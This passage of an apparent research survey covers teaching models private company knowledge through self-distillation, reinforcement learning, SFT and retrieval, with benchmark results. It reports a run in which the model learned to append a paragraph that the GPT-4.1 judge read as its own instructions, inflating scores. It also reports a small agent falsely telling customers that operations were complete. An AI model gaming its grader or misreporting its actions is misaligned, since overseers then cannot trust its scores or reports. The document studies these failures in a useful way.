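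| Plain, after 30 more steps | 100 | 48 | 65 | 92.5 | 13.7 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| Masked, after 30 more steps | 100 | 74 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 14.5 | 55.8 | 34.1 |

After the extra 30 steps, the model trained with plain self-distillation mentioned pineapple in 35% of its answers to unrelated questions, compared with 6.5% for the model trained with the mask. SFT on Haiku's answers caused no such spillover, but it lowered the score on each mathematics test by about 4 points. The masked version lost 2 points on DAPO and none on GSM8K.

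Some of the spillover probably comes from the hint, which prompts the teacher to mention the fruit as well as misspell it. The SFT examples all mentioned the fruit too, but naturally, in answers about food. Changing the teacher seems to have caused most of the loss in specificity, since plain self-distillation lost 7 points in its first 300 steps and 28 in the next 30. The new teacher had already learned the habit, and the hint strengthened it. A style reward similarly made ChatGPT bring up goblins where they weren't wanted.

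Specificity is a useful measure because none of the four benchmarks would have revealed this problem. The plain version had its highest MMLU-Pro score when its specificity was lowest. But specificity covers only one kind of spillover. It wouldn't detect a model that had begun to misspell "pinecone" or change the spelling of a customer's brand name.

Self-distillation got the model to use the rule in almost every answer, but less consistently within an answer than SFT did. Even with the hint, the original teacher sometimes wrote "pineapple", and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities in those cases too. The SFT training answers came from a find-and-replace program, which doesn't make this mistake, so nearly every answer that used the rule after SFT used it throughout.

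The result for SFT on the model's own answers weakens the case for Applied Compute's method. This model followed the rule from start to finish in 84% of its answers, against 74% for the masked version, with perfect specificity and very similar benchmark scores. Feng and Vaid describe the run as mostly a thought experiment, because a company's examples usually come from existing documents. That objection is fair for documents written by staff, but a company could also put the hint in the model's prompt, have the model write examples, discard those that break the rule and fine-tune on the rest without the hint. Feng and Vaid don't report a comparison with this approach.

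Shenfeld and colleagues tried something similar on a task where the model had to choose the right software tool. Imitating the hinted teacher's answers worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as self-distillation on the student's own answers. So on-policy training can improve on imitating the teacher, though the spelling experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Rewarding answers while the hint is visible

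Feng and Vaid also tried reinforcement learning with the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model could then follow the rule, and the grader rewarded answers that used "pinapple" and never "pineapple".

When they removed the hint, the training had no visible effect. The update had made "pinapple" more likely after a prompt that already contained the rule, which is the same problem as teaching an acronym from a list of candidates in the prompt. When they left the hint in, specificity fell dramatically (shown in a graph, without figures). The likely cause is that the grader failed any answer that didn't mention the fruit, even if it broke no spelling rule, so the model could earn more reward by bringing pineapple up.

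A model can learn to do without a hint even if it generates its training answers with one. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) wanted a 4-billion-parameter model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI". After plain self-distillation, the model scored 0% on direct questions about its identity. They then had the model write half its training answers with a paragraph about this identity in the prompt, but removed the paragraph when computing the student's probabilities for the update, so the model had to learn to make those answers likely without it. The model then gave the right name in 52 to 67% of answers, depending on the version.

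Plain self-distillation probably failed here because the loss covered only tokens the student had written. The student never wrote "EdgeRunner", so the loss could penalise the wrong names but could not make the right one more likely. Feng and Vaid's loss also covered candidate words the student had not written.

Lazaridis and colleagues also used a mask, but without a judge. Their mask keeps only the tokens that the hint makes more likely. After training on these tokens, the model used the name in 50% of answers. After training on the tokens that the hint made less likely or barely affected, it used the name in none. This kind of mask suits names and spellings better than reasoning. In mathematics, where the hint was a worked solution, it lowered the score on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 38.3%, perhaps because the tokens that the hint made more likely often gave away the answer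 to the particular problem.

### Hints for a company's agents

Sallade and Scharfstein (2026), in *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, report that by August 2026 Applied Compute was using the method to teach models internal formats and correct failed calls to software tools, among other things. Applied Compute sells this service and the platform it runs on, and the account gives no success rates or before-and-after scores, so it is more useful as a description of the work than as evidence that the work succeeds.

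Much of that work goes into choosing the hint. The easiest way to test a hint is to run the task with and without it. If the hint doesn't improve the answer, the student has nothing to learn from it. "Do better" is a poor hint, while telling the model that it has two attempts left and should run the checker first is a good one. Sallade and Scharfstein found that rewording a hint without changing its content made little difference to the update.

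An independent experiment partly supports this. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of one model with different kinds of hint from different sources. Switching between a worked solution, feedback and a rephrased question typically changed how far the model moved per token from its original probabilities by a factor of 7.2. Changing who wrote the hint, or how they checked it, typically changed this distance by a factor of 1.4. But the source could still greatly affect accuracy, which on logic puzzles differed by 42 points depending on where the worked solutions came from.

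A hint can also give away too much. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested hints that included another agent's reasoning about a customer's order, with order numbers and refund amounts. With these hints, a small model made no tool call in 33% of its attempts. In most of those cases it quoted an order number or price from the hint, and it often told the customer that an operation was complete when it had done nothing. A teacher that behaved this way would give high probability to false confirmations.

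Sallade and Scharfstein recommend placing the hint just before the mistake, since the teacher's and student's predictions differ most right after the hint. In their example, a customer asks to cancel all upcoming flights and offers a user ID, but Qwen3-4B calls a tool that needs a reservation number it doesn't have. With a description of the tools inserted just before that call, the teacher gives more probability to "_user" than to "_reservation" in the tool's name. It also gives more probability to "I" than to "My" in a nearby sentence, an irrelevant difference that the mask is meant to leave out.

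*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement between teacher and student also fades over the course of answers to science questions. It was 3.3 times larger in the first quarter of an answer than in the last. Once the student has written a generic opening, even a teacher with the right information mostly assigns high probability to a generic continuation.

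The last step is to check what the model has learned. Applied Compute's platform shows which tokens contribute most to each update, so a researcher can notice during training that a hint about tool calls is mostly changing the model's wording. Sallade and Scharfstein describe runs in which the target behaviour improved within ten steps but the gain didn't generalise, because the model had memorised a narrow set of examples or copied an unrelated habit of the teacher.

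The method can learn from stored transcripts, which is useful when a company can't repeat a task, such as handling a real customer's cancellation. It needs only one attempt and a correction, whereas GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. But the old transcripts gradually become off-policy as training changes the model.

Sallade and Scharfstein say that going from known mistakes to broader improvements is still a research problem. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) supports their view. It retested two self-distillation methods on mathematics, code, science and tool use, and found that their reported gains often didn't carry over to new problems.

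### Does the method also carry facts?

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can. In their test on the 2025 disasters, their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), beat SFT by 9 points when the teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer. The gap was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. SDFT scored 98% on these, SFT 80% and mid-training 7%.

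SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of a hint. On science questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. The trained models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. This wording carried over from the hint, and leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented it.

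SDFT's success with facts depends partly on forward KL. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* compared forward and reverse KL on questions about biomedical articles. The score is 1 when the model's top answer is right and less when the right answer is lower in its list. When the student, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the training answers, it averaged 0.324 with reverse KL and 0.450 with forward KL. Before training, it scored 0.151 without the article in its prompt and 0.748 with it. Having the teacher write the training answers didn't help with reverse KL.

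Long private strings cause another problem, which the same paper shows with random codes. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the teacher's corrections after that point are for codes that start with X, so the student has to learn A before it can practise B. When the student was trained with forward KL on its own answers, recall collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while training on the teacher's answers still worked.

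In *RoCo-ACE*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) address the facts that the student leaves out. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which can also read images, on recent news and on people and places it didn't know. In one example, a user asks about a museum in a photograph. The student names the wrong museum but correctly mentions Amsterdam and street art. Self-distillation can reinforce those words, but it helps only indirectly with the missing name, STRAAT Museum, and its opening date.

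The method has two parts. RoCo gives extra weight to the words in the student's answer that the reference answer supports. For each token $y_t$, it compares the teacher's probability with and without the reference $a$:

$$\Delta_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, a, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = w_0 + \beta \max(0, \Delta_t - \tau).$$

Here $q$ is the teacher and $w_t$ is the token's weight in the loss. Every token has a weight of at least $w_0$, and $\tau$ filters out small differences. ACE is SFT restricted to the names, dates, numbers and short factual phrases in the reference answer, with extra weight on those the student left out. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average score on six tests of other abilities, both in percent.

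| Method | New facts | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| SDFT | 20.9 | 55.1 |
| RoCo | 23.7 | 56.6 |
| ACE alone | 25.1 | 53.6 |
| SDFT with ACE | 25.9 | 55.3 |
| RoCo-ACE | 27.6 | 56.5 |

Adding ACE to SDFT gained 5.0 points on the new facts, while changing only the weights gained 2.8. Imitating a few chosen words seems to teach the model more of the facts, and self-distillation mainly protects its other abilities. Without that protection, SFT on whole answers lowered the score on a safety test from 82.6% to 30.9%, compared with 81.5% for RoCo-ACE. Even the best method got almost three quarters of the questions about new facts wrong.

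SDFT did far better in its own experiment, perhaps because the training questions repeatedly covered a small set of articles. The tests also differed in other ways, including the use of images.

Self-distillation doesn't always protect other abilities this well. *MixSD* (2026) reports an experiment in which models memorised invented facts. With Qwen3-4B, SFT and self-distillation both reached 100% recall. However, the average score on five tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 82.6% to 43.2% with SFT and to 60.6% with self-distillation. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, self-distillation did more damage than SFT.

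The same experiment included the simpler method that Feng and Vaid left out. The model wrote answers with the fact in its prompt, then learned to imitate those answers without the fact in its prompt. Qwen3-4B recalled 99% of the facts this way and averaged 76.4% on the other tests, well above self-distillation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still lost most of its other abilities, so a company would have to test this method on its own model. Mixing in tokens that the model wrote without the fact raised Qwen3-4B's average to 79.9% but lowered recall to 85%.

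Talaei and colleagues tested the case closest to a company's own documents, an invented internal memo from a fictional cooperative. In their method, the student generates the text by default, and the hinted teacher takes over wherever the two disagree strongly. The teacher generated up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end. The method came within 1.35 points of ordinary self-distillation while training on 48% fewer tokens. Imitating the teacher's answers alone reached nearly the same accuracy, so that method, which takes less compute, may be enough for a single memo.

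## Private databases and code libraries: training a model to use facts it is given

A company can also leave its facts outside the weights and train the model to use them. Scale AI, which supplies training data and builds AI systems for businesses, did this for a global insurance company. It trained a model to turn plain-English questions about the insurer's financial data into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning raised the share of correct queries from 18.8% to 40.6%.

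The model could already write SQL, which is a public language. Scale put the insurer's private tables and its rules for reading them in the prompt, so the model didn't have to learn them from the reward.

### One question at the insurer

Experts wrote 506 examples for the project. Scale and the insurer also built a knowledge base of table schemas (lists of each table's columns), sample queries and business rules. Suppose an analyst asks, "How much did we pay out on motor claims last quarter?" One episode would go like this:

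1. A search of the knowledge base finds the schema of a table called CLM_TXN, a similar query about home claims, and a rule that "paid out" excludes money recovered from reinsurers.
2. The model reads the question and all three pieces of text, then writes several queries.
3. A program runs each query and compares the result with the correct one. A query that ignores the rule about reinsurers returns the wrong total and earns nothing.
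4. GRPO makes the successful queries more likely.

The model can learn from the reward to check and apply the retrieved rules. Chan and colleagues similarly say that training mainly improved how well queries matched the schema and the question's meaning.

A starting success rate of 18.8% is also high enough for GRPO. If every question had that rate, about 96% of groups of 16 queries would contain both correct and incorrect ones, compared with 0.16% for the acronym.

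The Scale team took two steps that matter for any project of this kind. They tested whether the retrieved text contained all the information needed to write the correct SQL query, since training cannot make up for a missing table name. They also replaced functions such as CURRENT_DATE with a fixed date. The data was historical, so a correct query for "last quarter" would otherwise have returned different results depending on when it ran.

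### How large the gain was

The largest model in the comparison, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, scored 21.9% without tuning. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues did not include GPT-5 or Claude. They explain in an earlier version of the report that the insurer could not send sensitive database information to outside providers.

The report's summary gives the tuned model's score as 46.9% instead of 40.6%, possibly because it refers to a different Qwen3 model. All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have had only 32 questions. In that case, the untuned model got 6 right, the 480-billion-parameter model 7, and the tuned model 13 or 15. Training probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

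Chan and colleagues show their SFT scores on this task only in a chart and don't claim in the text that reinforcement learning beat SFT. They do make that claim for their other task, which they developed with a law firm.

### Contracts, search tools and a fooled judge

In the law firm's task, the model answered questions about contracts of 20 to 100 pages. It could open a page, search for exact text or search by meaning, and could do so several times before answering. Practising lawyers wrote or checked about 4,000 questions and answers, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's answer meant the same as the lawyers' answer.

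Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of several Qwen3 models by 17 to 29 points. Models trained this way scored about 10 points higher than models trained by SFT on GPT-5's successful answers. The best tuned model reached 83.6%, against 79.6% for GPT-5. *Training the Next Generation of Enterprise Agents* (Jenks and Denton, 2025) had reported similar results on another of Scale's internal tool-use tests, where reinforcement learning added up to 31 points and SFT added 12.

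The comparison with GPT-5 isn't entirely even, because the team had tuned the search tools for its own models. Adding text search lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 73% to 68% but raised GPT-4.1's from 64% to 67%. Each contract also had more than 130 questions on average, and the report doesn't say whether the test contracts were also used in training. If they were, the model may have memorized some of their contents.

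When the contract did not contain the answer to a question, the tuned model correctly said so 79% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5 and 5% for the SFT model. Only 5% of the questions in the SFT training data were unanswerable, which may explain the SFT model's poor result, but the reinforcement learning data had the same imbalance.

This kind of score can mislead. In an earlier run, the model learned to end its answers with a separate paragraph stating that the question was unanswerable. The judge treated this paragraph as part of its own instructions and gave a high reward. Between steps 100 and 300, the model's score rose from 71% to 90% with the original judge prompt, but fell from 56% to 32% with a new one that guarded against the trick. A model can also do very well on unanswerable questions by calling every question unanswerable, but the final model's 83.6% accuracy suggests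 that it wasn't doing this.

### C3 AI's type system

A database schema fits in a prompt. A whole programming framework is harder to supply this way, as C3 AI, a maker of business software, found with its own. Developers on its platform use the C3 AI Type System, a private language for defining data models and business logic, along with closed-source code libraries. Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, report how well different systems completed 97 functions, which unit tests then checked:

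| System | Tests passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents with tools | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's own 27-billion-parameter model | 74% | under 1 second |

Delgoshaie and colleagues say that a single search gave no measurable improvement, and conclude that the models lacked the fluency to use what they retrieved. This may be partly right, but the same models passed about 60% once they had tools and more context, so a single search may have found too little. Scale's check, which puts exactly the right pages in the prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the models still failed, the problem would be fluency, not retrieval.

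C3 AI built Narwhal in two stages. The team first mid-trained the model on the company's private code, which put the names of types and methods into the weights. They then collected questions that the model kept answering badly and wrote a rubric covering structure, syntax, and the correct methods and parameters. A language model scored each answer against the rubric, and the team used GRPO to train the model on those scores.

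OpenAI's Copernicus example also put private facts in the grader's prompt. But Narwhal had already seen C3 AI's code, so it had a reasonable chance of producing the right method name, which the judge could then reward.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new questions from 65% to 83%. It also added 6 to 8 points on the code test, or six to eight more functions out of 97, although the training contained no code-completion tasks. Some of that gain could be chance.

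It's hard to tell how much each stage contributed to Narwhal's 74%. C3 AI says mid-training alone levels off at a domain score of about 75%. If that score is from the same code test, reinforcement learning should have taken the model above 80%. The company attributes a considerable part of its progress to mid-training, and says applying the same recipe to each stronger open model produced a better specialist. It doesn't report testing what Narwhal forgot during training.

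The figures date from April 2026, and newer general models may do better as agents. But they would have to become much faster to replace Narwhal for suggesting code while a developer types.

### Thomson Reuters: from light tuning to a full retraining

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information as well as news, first tried a lighter method, simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the target tasks but worse at others, according to Lorica (2026), *What I learned from companies training their own models*, an article that draws on an interview with the firm's chief technology officer. Lorica gives no scores for these early attempts.

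The firm then moved to a much larger project, which produced a family of models called Thomson. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, the technical report, describe changing all the weights of two open Qwen models in several stages:

- changing the model's values, for example to make it more politically neutral;
- mid-training, which Lorica says used a mixture of 200 billion tokens;
- two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely;
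- reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like accurate citations and good research reports.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit forgetting at every stage, partly by mixing in older kinds of data. They also kept retesting the model on a small sample of questions from many public benchmarks. The table compares the percentage scores of the larger Thomson model and the Qwen model it started from.

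| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Harvey's legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting, but factuality and robustness also fell. Still, the gains are broad and the losses fairly small. These scores cover only the start and end of the process, so they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other stages.

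Thomson Reuters argues that training on its private material produces gains "that content access alone does not." The table supports this for some kinds of work. Every model had the same tools on benchmarks that required them, and training added 15 points on Harvey's benchmark but less than 2 on legal research reports, where the original Qwen model was already good.

The firm also had experts compare answers without knowing which system had written them. They chose Thomson's answers over those of each of five rival systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in 53% to 62% of comparisons. But Thomson could search the firm's legal databases and news, while the rivals could search only the web, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the content.

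The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, and development as a whole cost about $40 million. According to Lorica, Thomson handles 5 to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, the firm's legal assistant, where it is mainly used to read large collections of documents. Commercial models and smaller ones do the rest.

### When reinforcement learning adds to SFT

All three companies used reinforcement learning, but SFT takes fewer resources, so it helps to know when the extra stage is worth adding. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* examined this for structured outputs, using the public dataset ABO and controlling for task difficulty. It found that "headroom alone is not enough". A model that still makes many mistakes after SFT has room to improve, but GRPO won't necessarily improve it.

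One likely reason is that too few groups have mixed rewards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives a threshold success rate of 8.3% for groups of eight rollouts. Below it, most groups contain only failures and so provide no training signal. With 16 rollouts per group, the threshold is 4.2%.

Too much SFT can cause the same problem. Aphale and Liu found that longer SFT raised the model's first-attempt success rate but lowered its success rate over ten attempts after GRPO. The model had begun to give nearly the same answer every time, so its rollouts seldom differed in reward. The SFT model with the best first-attempt score may therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

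A better test is to sample several answers to each question and count the questions that get both right and wrong answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a model's success over several tries predicted its success after reinforcement learning well.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which trains agents on simulated office and customer-service work, selects its training tasks in this way. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a reward based on whether the right database records have changed by the end of the task. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, gives results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model after 50 steps of GRPO on 187 tasks. The researchers ran each of 507 test tasks 20 times. The average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and the number of tasks that succeeded every time rose from 38 to 107, but the number that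 succeeded at least once fell from 453 to 446.

So the model became more reliable at work it could already do some of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found much the same for 20 published models in physics and mathematics. After reinforcement learning, they finished within the token limit more often and answered more consistently, but they rarely solved problems that the original models had failed in all eight tries. Reliability may be what a company workflow lacks, since an agent that files an insurance claim correctly half the time isn't much use.

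The number of steps in the task also seems to matter. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) compares the two methods on a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. On tool use over several turns, SFT lowered accuracy from 54.12% to 53.25%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 59.50%. On customer-management tasks that mostly took one turn, SFT scored slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for reinforcement learning. In a long task, a model has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. These mistakes occur in its own rollouts, but it may never see them in someone else's finished examples.

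SFT may still have to come before reinforcement learning. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when researchers skipped SFT on search tasks, the model produced fewer answers in a valid format.

SFT has a much clearer advantage when the private rule is missing from the prompt. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, Sarı trained a 14-billion-parameter model on credit decisions that depended on a hidden rule about VIP customers. Accuracy was 34% before training, 43% after GRPO and 88% after SFT.

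The two methods can also work in sequence on the same private material. *Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes teaching a model a private naming scheme for equipment. After SFT, the model gave the right tag for "supply air static pressure setpoint" when the question asked for a tag. When the user left out the word "tag", it answered "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint", a plausible name that wasn't in the scheme. Leung reports that a short run of GRPO fixed this where more SFT had not. The model had already learned the tags from SFT, so GRPO only had to train it to use them when the question was worded differently. This is one engineer's account of one project, but it fits Yang and colleagues' finding about half-remembered public facts.

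### Facts in the prompt or facts in the weights

The simplest reason to keep facts outside the model is that they are easier to update. If C3 AI renames a method, Narwhal may keep writing the old name until the company retrains it, whereas the insurer only has to edit its knowledge base to change a fact. Lorica likewise recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into the weights.

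Deleting information from a model is even harder. A company can remove a client's file from a search index in minutes, but to be confident that a model no longer retains the file's contents, the company would have to go back to weights from before the model saw the file and repeat the later training without it.

Access rights are another reason to retrieve facts rather than train them into the model's weights. A search system can check who is asking before it fetches a salary table or a confidential contract. A model with the salaries in its weights has no such check, so anyone who can prompt it might extract them. The company could train a separate model for each level of access, but this soon becomes impractical. Retrieved facts also come with a source. Thomson Reuters (2026) stresses that lawyers need citations that hold up when checked. A model is more likely to provide these if the document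 is in its context.

The best arguments for storing knowledge in a model's weights are speed and fluency. A two-minute wait is acceptable for a report that an agent prepares overnight but too long for code completion. Some knowledge is also hard to look up. A single function written for C3 AI's platform may depend on dozens of small conventions, and a search based on the function's description may not find them all. GRIN also beat retrieval on questions that needed several facts at once.

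Many companies will want to train some knowledge into the model's weights and have the model look up the rest. Thomson's model holds a great deal of legal language and background in its weights, and searches current databases for the particular case or statute. Scale's approach makes more sense for an insurer that has a few hundred example queries and doesn't have tens of millions of dollars to spend.

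A model may still memorize facts that are kept in the prompt during training. The insurer's table names appeared in the queries that Scale rewarded, so training may have made the model more likely to produce those names even without the schema. If accuracy fell after the columns were renamed in both the database and the prompt, that would show the model had been relying partly on memory. The insurer could also ask the model for the table names with no schema in the prompt, to see whether it might reveal them to someone without access to the database. Chan and colleagues report neither test.

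## Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than imitation

Even when a company keeps its facts in the prompt, training changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Mid-training on internal documents made Thinking Machines Lab's assistant much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning usually does less of this damage than SFT. The best-known explanation, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does.

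### Equal success, unequal losses

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: solving math problems, answering chemistry questions, and choosing and calling software tools. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, using the same prompts. The GRPO runs used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty.

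Six benchmarks measured what the language models had forgotten, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, resolving pronouns, programming and instruction following. The robot's test was to open and close drawers.

A training run with conservative settings forgets little but also learns little, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and, at each level of success on the new task, compared the models that had kept the most old ability. As scores on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models lost most of their old ability only as they approached their highest accuracy on the new task.

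*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in other models. Its SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
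| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

### The nearest solution that earns reward

Suppose the drug company's grader accepts a batch date written as either "3 June 2026" or "03JUN2026". Before training, the model writes the first format 40% of the time, the second 1% of the time, and something the grader rejects 59% of the time.

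The simplest kind of reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, keeps the ones that earn reward and trains the model on those. If the reward accepts two date formats and the model already writes one 40 times as often as the other, the accepted answers have the same ratio, so the trained model still writes the common format about 98% of the time. But if the company's example documents all use the rare format, such as "03JUN2026", supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them pushes the model towards a format it almost never used.

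KL divergence puts a number on the difference. If $P$ is the base success rate and $q$ is the original model $\pi_0$ restricted to correct answers, then $q(y) = \pi_0(y)/P$ for every correct $y$, and

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = -\log P.$$

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that no other always-correct model is closer to the original. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the nearest always-correct model. One condition is that any blend of two possible models is also a possible model. This isn't generally true of neural networks, so the convergence result describes an idealised case.

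The next table applies this to the dates. Its last column gives the divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, for a model $\pi$ that is right 99% of the time.

| Training | Common format | Rare format | Distance if always right | Distance at 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's own correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| SFT on examples in the common format | 100% | 0% | 0.92 | 2.1 |
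| SFT on examples in the rare format | 0% | 100% | 4.61 | 4.5 |

GRPO doesn't filter answers this neatly. It samples the common format more often and so reinforces it more, but that can't move the model much further than in the second row. SFT on the common format also keeps the model close to where it started. Imitation moves a model far when the examples differ from what the model would have written.

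### A law of forgetting

*RL's Razor* proposes that the distance in the last column, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. If so, a company could estimate forgetting during training by measuring this distance, without testing every old ability.

The researchers tested the law on a small network that could read handwritten digits and recognise pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of a 4, so the network had many equally good solutions. When they plotted the network's losses on clothing against KL divergence, the results for both methods fell on a single curve, which explained 96% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

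They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions, and used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the choice of training method, at least for small networks. In the language models, where both KL divergence and accuracy are harder to measure, the curve explained 71% of the variation.

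### Which part of reinforcement learning helps

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, including its KL penalty, and any of these differences might protect old abilities. However, the models in *RL's Razor* kept their abilities without the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without it and found similar results, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

Another possibility is that models benefit from learning what not to write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods:

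| Method | Model's own answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | yes | no | low |
| SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers from outside sources | no | yes | high |
| SFT | no | no | high |

The wrong answers made little difference. What mattered was whether the model trained on its own current answers.

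*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar gap between the methods, with SFT lowering one general-knowledge score from 47.5% to 30.6%, but attributes it to GRPO's advantage calculation, which makes smaller updates when rewards within a group vary a lot. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO, but in four of six comparisons it forgot about as little. In the other two, both on instruction following, it lost a few points more than GRPO, so the advantage calculation may help somewhat.

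To limit forgetting, the answers must also come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues still saw severe forgetting when they used SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points, more than it lost with the larger model's answers. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's account of why a model can deteriorate when it imitates its own stored answers.

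Training a student model on its own fresh answers can spare it some of its teacher's forgetting. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew trained a model by SFT to fix bugs with as few edits as possible, which lowered its score on a general coding test to 28.6%. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 32.0%. Using the SFT model as the teacher for on-policy distillation produced a student that scored 29.7% and was also better at the editing task. The recovery in general coding was small.

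### How few weights change

Reinforcement learning also appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related methods changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed at least 85%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights stayed the same after thousands of training steps.

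The changed weights were spread through nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated two training runs but allowed only those weights to change, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the original runs and did at least as well overall. Most weights seemed to stay unchanged mainly because the training data was close to what the model already wrote. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, whereas a preference-training method left only about 7% unchanged when its data was unfamiliar to the model. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference.

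Many weights look untouched after reinforcement learning only because of rounding, so their apparent stability doesn't show that old abilities survive in untouched weights. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and a typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Small updates can add up if the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, but this takes many steps.

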